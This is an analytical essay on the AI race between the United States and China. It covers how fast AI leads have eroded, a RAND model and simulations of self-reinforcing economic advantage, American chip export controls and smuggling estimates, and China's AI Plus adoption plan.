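| Outcome | Case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
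| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, A does better by racing whatever B does. In the last, A gains nothing by racing if B does not, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is not strictly dominant, but A still never does worse by racing and does better if B races, so even a small suspicion that B will race would favor racing. The conclusion that A should hold back therefore depends on their claim that A's restraint makes B less likely to race. They think it does, and that A can turn B into a competitor by racing.

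### How quickly leads have eroded

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reaches the same conclusion about racing, based on evidence that AI leads are short. It starts with three reasons people give for expecting leads to last. Frontier developers need data centres costing billions of dollars, which newcomers struggle to match. Export controls can keep the best chips from rivals. And customers who have built a company's AI into their work find it expensive to switch.

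It contrasts this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's rating was 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent higher in February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems.

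Falling costs explain part of this. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1, a model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though its total development costs were probably much higher.

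Knowledge also spreads through published models and through people. Developers released the parameters of about 66 per cent of new foundation models (large general-purpose ones) in 2023, up from 44 per cent the year before. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and outsiders soon built many variants of it. Researchers who change employers take their methods and judgement with them, even if they leave their documents behind. In 2022, 47 per cent of leading AI researchers had earned their first degree in China.

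These figures are harder to convert into months of lead. A gap on a test with a maximum score must close as both sides approach the maximum, even if one side's systems remain better at harder work. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem with their own evidence of convergence. They also show why small differences can matter more on long tasks. If every step of a task must succeed, the chance of finishing it is the chance of succeeding at one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right and one that gets 98 per cent right look almost identical on single questions, but over 50 steps the first finishes about 61 per cent of the time and the second about 36 per cent. Running a research project is much closer to a long task than to a single question.

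The evidence is also more about the quality of models than their use. A developer could lose its technical lead but keep its customers because of the cost of switching. Still, the record to early 2025 supports the critics on the technical lead itself. American developers' measured advantage over the best Chinese models shrank even though they had far more money and computing power.

### What changes when AI does the research

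Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when people did most AI research. A leader's models then contributed little to its next models, so its research was not much faster than anyone else's. The dominance argument is about what happens when a leader's models contribute enough to make its research much faster. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the AI race a dangerous fiction in his essay on it, accepts that AI might at some point be able to consolidate a leader's advantage indefinitely.

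A lead can stay the same length in months while growing much larger in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by the economist Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. They think automated research could make this three to six times faster. Suppose a follower is six months behind. At the recent pace, the leader has the equivalent of twice the follower's computing power. If automation makes the leader's software progress four times faster, its effective computing power doubles every six weeks. When the follower automates its own research six months after the leader, it is still six months behind, but the leader now has 16 times its effective computing power.

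A 16-fold advantage may not be decisive. In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use for their main results, doubling computing power lowers the error that training can remove by about 10 per cent, and multiplying it by 16 lowers that error by about 35 per cent. That is a real advantage, but not obviously enough to disarm a nuclear power. Automated research might also run into diminishing returns. If the leader's progress stalled for six months while the follower kept going, the follower would catch up.

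Secrecy could slow the follower further, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage it. Secrecy would weaken several of the ways followers caught up before. They could copy published models and visible products, but a company might keep its best research systems to itself. The erosion of leads up to 2025 is therefore good evidence of how quickly advances spread under open conditions, but much weaker evidence about a leader that automates its research and keeps it secret.

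### The RAND model

Sytsma tries to specify when a lead fades and when it reinforces itself. He calls a self-reinforcing lead a *decisive economic advantage*. A leader has this advantage when economic feedback widens the gap faster than a follower can close it, so that the follower's best available policies no longer restore a balance. The leader does not need world domination or even military superiority.

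His model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. It follows three gaps:

- Δx, the technology gap: how much better the leader's technology is.
- Δz, the adoption gap: how much more widely the leader has put AI to work. Sytsma calls this deployment.
- Δh, the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two sides' levels. Zero means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

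rate of change of Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, the outside advantages that widen the gaps for a limited time and then fade. The three λ terms describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means that the gap tends to close, which for technology happens through imitation and spillover. With λx = −0.14, for example, half the technology gap disappears in about five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λx means that the technology gap tends to grow, because better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster.

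The remaining terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). A leader cannot run more AI than its hardware allows, so τ lowers adoption when the adoption gap exceeds the hardware gap. Δy is the income gap, and μ describes how much more a richer leader invests in hardware.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over and both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. The lead still grows if

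βρ > λxλz.

In words, the product of learning from use and the boost that better technology gives to use must exceed the product of the rates at which the technology and adoption gaps fade. A technology gap of 1 can sustain an adoption gap of ρ divided by the size of λz, which can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If the result is more than 1, the technology gap is larger after one trip round the loop than it was at the start.

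If λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, their product is 0.03. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is only 0.01, but grows if both are 0.2, because their product is 0.04. Spillover alone therefore does not guarantee convergence, which corrects the critics on an important point. But the growth can be extremely slow. In the second case the gaps eventually widen by less than 3 per cent a year and take about 26 years to double, so a lead that is self-reinforcing in Sytsma's sense may still leave decades to respond.

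The *hardware-reinvestment loop* operates when hardware is scarce. The leader earns more, buys more computing capacity, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns more again. With investment that adjusts quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The left side is learning from use multiplied by reinvestment. The right side is the fading of the technology gap multiplied by the fading of the hardware gap that remains after reinvestment. With λx = −0.15, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.5, reinvestment (μ) must be above about 0.046. In Sytsma's calibration, that means spending nearly 5 per cent of national income a year on AI infrastructure. His lowest value, 0.3 per cent, is close to worldwide spending on cloud computing in 2025, and his highest, 10 per cent, represents something like wartime mobilisation. On these numbers, the loop requires spending well above the 2025 level.

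A shortage of chips or electricity can slow the leader's adoption of AI, which gives the follower time to catch up. But if the leader can pay to relieve the shortage and the follower cannot, the shortage helps the leader stay ahead.

When investment is slow and factories, offices and equipment take time to adjust to the leader's better technology, incomes take longer to diverge, but a self-reinforcing technology gap keeps growing and the follower still falls behind.

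### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these terms for advanced AI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment adjusted quickly or slowly, then looked at the outcome after 20 years. He counted a 100-fold income gap as extreme divergence. To open that gap in that time from an equal start, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

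| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Diverged but stayed below 100-fold, fast investment | Reached 100-fold, fast investment | Reached 100-fold, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About 20 per cent of runs converged, regardless of the length of the head start. The feedback terms determine whether a gap closes or grows, while a longer head start means that a growing gap starts out larger. With fast investment, the share of runs reaching the 100-fold mark rose from 45.8 per cent to 62.0 per cent as the head start lengthened from 3 to 24 months.

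Of the runs that reached the mark, 96 per cent had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing AI progress, and these took about ten years on average. Another 80 runs, or 4 per cent, reached it later through hardware reinvestment. Only two relied on the loop between learning and adoption alone, even though with Sytsma's ranges the inequality βρ > λxλz would hold in about six out of seven draws without self-reinforcement. The inequality assumes plentiful hardware, but a leader whose adoption grows quickly soon runs short of it, and this shortage was a large part of what held leaders back in the simulations.

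### How much the percentages mean

Sytsma presents the results as an exploration of possible regimes, and the shares in the table depend directly on the ranges he chose. The 62 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that a two-year head start ends in dominance. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight, or 62.5 per cent, were positive. Every run with a positive λx diverges by construction, whatever values the other parameters take within their ranges.

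The results depend heavily on whether AI progress reinforces itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of these, roughly 78 per cent, reached the 100-fold mark. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, 82, or about 5 per cent, reached that mark, and more than half converged. The simulations therefore strongly support the claim that a lead is likely to become enormous if AI progress reinforces itself and the gains stay with the leader, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those conditions will hold.

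Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation and spillover. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about the last figure. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.10, and a uniform draw from −0.30 to 0.10 would be positive one time in four.

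The calculation also seems inconsistent with how the equation uses its result. The calculation gives a fixed yearly addition to the technology gap, but the equation multiplies λx by the gap's current size. The two agree only when the gap, Δx, is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. For larger gaps, the equation makes the lead grow faster than the estimate justifies.

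Sytsma labels every run with a positive λx an "intelligence explosion", so the label also covers very different speeds. If the leader's technology starts about 40 per cent better and nothing but λx affects the gap, the technology gap reaches 100-fold in about five years at λx = 0.5 and in 26 years at λx = 0.1. Aschenbrenner had the fast case in mind, or something faster, while a government facing the slow case would have time to change policy several times.

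At the other end, many of the runs that diverged did so only slightly. Those that stayed below the 100-fold mark had an average income ratio of just 1.3 after 20 years. Such a gap may matter, particularly if it is still growing, but a rival with three-quarters of the leader's income is far from helpless. With fast investment and a three-month head start, a third of all runs ended in this group.

A head start in the simulations also differs from a lead as planners usually measure it. It is a period during which outside advantages widen each gap by as much as 1 a year on the logarithmic scale. At the middle of the range, and setting aside feedback and fading, two years of this would leave the leader about seven times richer, and three months about 28 per cent richer. The rising shares in the table thus compare a modest advantage with one that is already huge, and they do not show what happens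 to a company whose best model is simply 24 months older than its rival's.

Several of Sytsma's other simplifications make extreme outcomes more likely. His model leaves out the possibility that imitation might become more rewarding as the gap grows, and he notes that including it would turn some cases of endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model also leaves out alliances against the leader and ordinary trade, through which a follower could buy the leader's AI services. He assumes that AI systems stay reliable and under control, which excludes the danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think could deprive the winner of its prize. His assumption that AI fully replaces human labour matters less, because divergence remained possible when he relaxed it, although AI's contribution to income could grow more slowly while people still did much of the work.

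Some results are more robust. Lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold changed the share of runs reaching it by only about one percentage point. Sytsma also varied the main terms by 20 per cent in a few example cases, and the type of outcome almost never changed. In one of those cases, all three gaps faded quickly on their own, but strong learning from use and heavy reinvestment still produced a divergence comparable to an intelligence explosion.

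### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then tested how well a follower could respond late. He took the runs that had reached the 100-fold mark, went back to the point when the leader was five times richer, and applied one of two policies, each at three strengths, for the rest of the 20 years. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies it needs to expand. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms to slow the spread of the leader's AI in other countries.

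| Policy and strength | Avoided 100-fold, self-reinforcing AI | Average delay if not avoided | Avoided 100-fold, other runs | Average delay if not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
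| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Strong denial usually prevented the extreme outcome when the lead depended on accumulating hardware and experience, but when AI progress reinforced itself, even strong denial usually delayed that outcome by little more than a year. Containment did poorly in both cases because it did not affect most of the leader's research and hardware investment.

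The contrast makes sense, but it partly reflects how Sytsma represented the policies. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λx, which could be as high as 0.50 in these runs, so AI progress still reinforces itself in most of them. A policy that interfered more with the leader's research would look better. The results for the other runs come from only about 80 simulations and could change noticeably in a larger sample.

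Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The simulations partly support this for self-reinforcing AI, where strong denial avoided the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of runs when it began early, compared with 11.5 per cent when it began at a five-fold gap. In runs without self-reinforcing AI, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a five-fold gap tripled the share of runs that avoided the extreme outcome. A follower in that position would benefit from preparing a forceful measure even if it cannot act at the earliest point.

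The follower may not be able to carry out such a policy. By assumption, it has a fifth of the leader's income when the policy starts, and it must restrict the leader's supplies for up to two decades. That is conceivable if the follower or its allies control something the leader cannot replace, such as a stage of chip manufacturing. Most followers do not, and chip controls have so far been mainly a tool of the leading country. The leader in these simulations also does not retaliate or find other suppliers.

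Sytsma advises governments to watch the strength of the feedback instead of waiting for a particular AI milestone. He suggests tracking how fast AI use is growing, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much developers learn from the use of their systems. Hardware spending is fairly visible because data centres are large and companies report what they invest, but learning from use is much harder to observe. Sytsma found no empirical basis for narrowing the range of β from zero to one, and the leading companies hold most of the records that could narrow it.

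## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models. Chinese companies still make, import, rent and smuggle chips, so the controls can at best delay their AI development. The value of that delay depends on when advanced AI arrives.

### From the first rule to the limits on renting

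Washington first restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as the electronics maker Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to all chips above certain performance limits, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The broader controls cut China off from the best products of Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design.

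Nvidia then sold versions of its chips in China that fell just under the limits. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, the department tightened the rules a year later to cover these versions and also restricted sales to companies operating abroad but headquartered in China. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

Chinese companies could still get better chips through other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close this route with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for exports to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for 18 allies, national caps for many other countries and a presumption of refusal for the most sensitive ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

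US policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. The administration halted exports of the H20 in April and told Nvidia three months later that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December, President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included outside testing, checks on buyers, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers. The policy aimed to earn money and keep Chinese companies using American technology while holding them a generation behind.

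Few H200s reached China at first. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), although the administration had by then licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

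Under the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to rent more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or face penalties. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

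### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates how much computing China's AI workloads need. The two estimates agree closely, which is some reason to trust them, though the second involves a good deal of guesswork.

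Epoch AI also estimated smuggling in two ways. One method starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, and gives about 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether investigators have found most of the trade or a tenth of it.

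Estimates of Chinese AI chip production seem to differ by a factor of ten. The market research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 13 per cent of the world total. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, that Huawei's production is 1 to 2 per cent of America's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it below 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

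| Quantity | Source | Central estimate | Range or cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power available to China | ChinaTalk | 2.7 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total | 2.8 million, from demand |
| Smuggled in 2024 | Center for a New American Security, in Epoch AI | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 | ChinaTalk, in Epoch AI | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
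| Smuggled by end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | IFP, in Feith | 1–2% of American output | 62,000–160,000 against 6.89 million, in units of Nvidia's B300 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | Epoch AI | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory |
| All Chinese vendors in 2026 | DIGITIMES | 13% of chips sold worldwide | 2.1 million chips |

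Chip quality explains most of the difference. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If Chinese chips were all a fifth to an eighth as powerful as other chips, 13 per cent of the chips would provide 2 to 3 per cent of the computing power. That is close to the other two estimates, though those cover only Huawei.

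China is much closer to the United States in existing computing power than in chip production. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, roughly a fivefold gap, and a RAND suggestion that the American advantage in large clusters could be tenfold. By IFP's figures, new American production in 2026 is about 40 to 110 times Huawei's. China has kept the gap in computing power this small by using foreign chips, and the gap should widen if it loses access to them.

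### What the latest rule could buy

The new rule therefore matters more than its modest threshold suggests. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, IFP estimated in October 2026 that China rented 24 per cent of its AI computing power abroad. Other estimates range from 20 to 30 per cent. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that IFP had expected the rented capacity to grow from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's total.

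These projections imply that China's total was due to roughly double during 2027, which allows a rough conversion from chips into time. If a country's computing power doubles every year, losing a share *s* of it sets the country back by

log₂[1 / (1 − s)] years.

Losing a quarter of their computing power would set Chinese companies back five months in computing power, and losing a third would set them back seven. This assumes that the rule stops all the renting and that Chinese companies replace none of it, so the real delay is probably shorter. Their models may also be delayed by less than their computing power, since better methods can make up some of the difference.

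Chinese companies expect the rule to have some effect. Tencent told investors that a future generation of its model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, is already running at 98 per cent of capacity, and some buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest domestic chips. If the American government enforces the rule, Chinese chipmakers have little spare capacity to fill the gap in 2027.

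### Amodei's case for acting before 2027

A delay of months could be very valuable if it comes at the right time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and Amodei feared that China could take the lead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make the advantage last. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

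This plan is for a window of AI advantage expected in a specific period. The chip shortage has to last only two or three years, so it hardly matters to the plan if China has an excellent chip industry by 2035.

Amodei was answering people who took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and so might be speeding up China's progress. Amodei replied that efficiency does not make chips less valuable, because developers put the savings into training stronger models and American companies can adopt the same methods. If both sides learn to do twice as much with each chip, a fivefold advantage in chips is still fivefold. His argument is weaker for methods that a Chinese developer keeps secret, but DeepSeek had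 published many of its own.

His confidence about smuggling has held up less well. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but even $10 billion would be hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. The two largest cases in Epoch AI's database involve about 250,000 H100-equivalents worth $4.2 billion. At that price, Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be worth about $11 billion. He was right that trade on this scale attracts attention, since public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. But many of those chips had probably reached China before the allegations appeared.

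By ChinaTalk's count, China already has access to the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, but many companies share them and use them to serve customers as well as to train models. The controls seem to have left China with enough computing power to compete but not enough to match the largest American projects. The chip industry historian Miller counts this as a success in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* and calls the 2022 decision prescient. He considers privileged access to chips one important reason American companies lead.

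### If the decisive years come in the 2030s

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord suggests that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the controls may have backfired by then, by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He writes that the White House considered this effect when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips, could also have reversed the West's advantage by 2035.

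That would be a negative carry-over. A Chinese government adviser quoted by The Straits Times takes much the same view, preferring to see the American curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves".

Suppose the controls bring the United States a benefit *b* if the decisive period comes while the shortage lasts, and a cost *c* if it comes after China has built a stronger industry than it otherwise would have. With a probability *p* of the early case, the controls are worthwhile if

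p·b > (1 − p)·c.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the chip shortage lasts that long, export controls are worthwhile on his estimate only if their benefit when AI arrives early is more than four times their harm when it arrives later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median date of 2030 for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For someone who gives early arrival a probability of one half, the benefit need only exceed the harm. People who agree about chips can therefore disagree about the policy because they give different odds of early arrival.

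The cost *c* may not arise, however. Huawei's computing output is now less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and that ratio would have to grow 43 per cent a year for nine years for Huawei to catch up by 2035. Epoch AI thinks the ratio could fall to 1 per cent in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. It would then have to nearly double every year for Huawei to catch up by the same date. China has caught up quickly in other industries, but these rates would be hard to achieve because Nvidia is also improving.

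Ord's argument also doesn't require China to draw level. The controls backfire if China ends up with more computing power than it would have had by buying American chips freely, or if it becomes able to supply rivals of the United States. They could also backfire by leading Chinese developers to stop needing American chips. Washington would then lose the threat of withholding them, which it may want most in the years just before advanced AI.

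### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Ord's argument is weaker if China would have done the same without the controls. Its leaders wanted a domestic industry long before 2022. They set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) says the government has given advanced chipmaking top priority for many years.

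The Chinese government could pay for chip factories more easily than it could persuade companies to buy inferior chips. Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips, which still had 55 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025. The controls gave these developers their own reason to buy domestic chips, because they could lose their supply from Nvidia at short notice. DIGITIMES names the unstable supply of American chips as one of three causes of the shift to domestic ones, alongside government policy and the growth of data centres. China was already trying to develop its own chips before the controls, but the controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers more customers.

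Beijing's recent behaviour suggests that looser controls would not now reverse this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that argument, but Ord's is similar. After Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese authorities reportedly approved imports in March 2026, but by November they were holding about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips provide nearly as much as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A government desperate for computing power would have let them in, so China appears willing to accept a shortage now to protect the market for its own producers.

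That willingness may be a result of the controls, since Chinese officials have seen over four years of changing rules how dependence on American chips can hurt them. Nobody can test this by rerunning those years without the controls. Still, it looks as if Washington could now prevent only a small part of China's effort by selling more chips.

A ban on selling finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on selling the machines that make chips limits Chinese companies' ability to meet that demand. CEIAS identifies lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and memory as the main bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) notes that the Netherlands and Japan have tightened their rules along with the United States. Equipment controls also give China a reason to develop its own machines,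 but that is likely to take longer than designing a chip, so these controls are the part of the policy that would remain most useful if the window of AI advantage came late.

### Tight controls now or a policy that can last

Evidence that AI will soon take over much of AI research would favour the tightest possible controls now, including an end to H200 sales and strict enforcement against renting. Evidence that Chinese companies cannot replace the foreign computing power they lose would also favour such controls. Current figures for Chinese chip output support this second point fairly well, at least for the next two years.

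The case for a slower policy would be stronger if Chinese chips were closing the gap in quality, if Chinese factories found a good domestic source of memory, or if AI progress slowed enough to make the 2030s the more likely window. The United States might then keep the equipment controls in place with its allies and sell China chips a fixed distance behind the frontier. Trump suggested something like this for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, saying China might be able to buy it in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such sales would give China more computing power in the meantime, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests they might no longer discourage domestic production.

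Alternating between the two approaches has few advantages on any timeline. Chinese buyers learn from each restriction that American supply is unreliable, and each relaxation gives them some of the computing power that the restriction withheld. Eisenhower made a similar complaint about stop-and-start defence planning, though he was worried about waste rather than what the Soviet Union would learn.

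A lasting policy must also withstand retaliation. In December 2024, China responded to wider chip controls by banning exports of several critical minerals to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that China extended the suspension after the November rule but kept the option of further action. The United States might manage with stockpiles and diplomacy for a two-year window, but over a decade it would need other sources of the minerals, which take years to develop.

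The new rule's legal basis may not be secure enough to last a decade either. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. The rule may be enough to cover 2027, but companies can challenge it and the next administration can withdraw it, so Congress would have to pass a law to cover a window in the 2030s.

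## China's AI Plus plan and the case for steady adoption

American export controls limit how much AI China can train and run, but in August 2025 China's central government, the State Council, set out to spread Chinese companies' AI through the whole economy. Its policy, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is usually called AI Plus and has goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Such a programme could be worth more than a few months' lead at the frontier if the benefits of AI come mainly from wide use, but it could be too slow to matter if AI systems soon take over AI research.

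### What the State Council ordered

AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. They include crop breeding, factory design, teaching, care of the elderly, government paperwork and disaster warnings. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal with no numerical target.

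The State Council lists eight kinds of support, covering models, data, computing power, places to develop and test applications, open-source software, education, finance and law, and security. Universities, for example, may count open-source work towards students' course credits. Government purchasing and "patient capital", from investors willing to wait years for a return, are meant to help companies through the early period. Officials are also to be more tolerant of failed trials. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates the work, while ministries and regions adapt it to their own conditions.

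The headline rates are hard to interpret, because the State Council did not say what they are percentages of or what they were in 2025. The Chinese original also includes "other applications", a phrase missing from the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Smart devices include connected cars, AI-equipped phones and wearables, so China could get closer to 70 per cent as people replace their old phones, even if no company changes how it works.

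Ministries and cities have since issued their own plans. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and CSET's page on the plan mentions selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Similar plans cover energy, in another CSET translation, and schools, in the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, went further than the national targets. Its government's AI Plus action plan (2025) set targets of more than 70 per cent by 2026 and 80 per cent by 2027, and its AI development plan for 2026–2030 (2026) repeats the national figure of 90 per cent for 2030. These documents show that officials have taken up the policy, but not that more people and companies use AI.

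AI Plus is a plan for steady adoption, even though it sets target dates. The 2027 target is a step towards later ones, and much of the support, such as training and shared datasets, would keep its value if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Economic Daily's *Promoting the Steady and Sustained Development of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025) also presented the plan as steady. Still, Chongqing's decision to aim for 70 per cent a year early shows how a milestone might turn into a small surge, because officials who want to beat a deadline can buy devices much faster than they can retrain a workforce.

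China is pursuing frontier AI as well as adoption. AI Plus also backs domestic AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into new model designs. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, treats it as a continuation of a 2017 plan for China to become a global AI leader by 2030. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies compete directly with American developers. American companies, meanwhile, need customers to adopt their models to earn back what they spend on training. Both countries want the best models, but they differ in how much weight they give to adoption.

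### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

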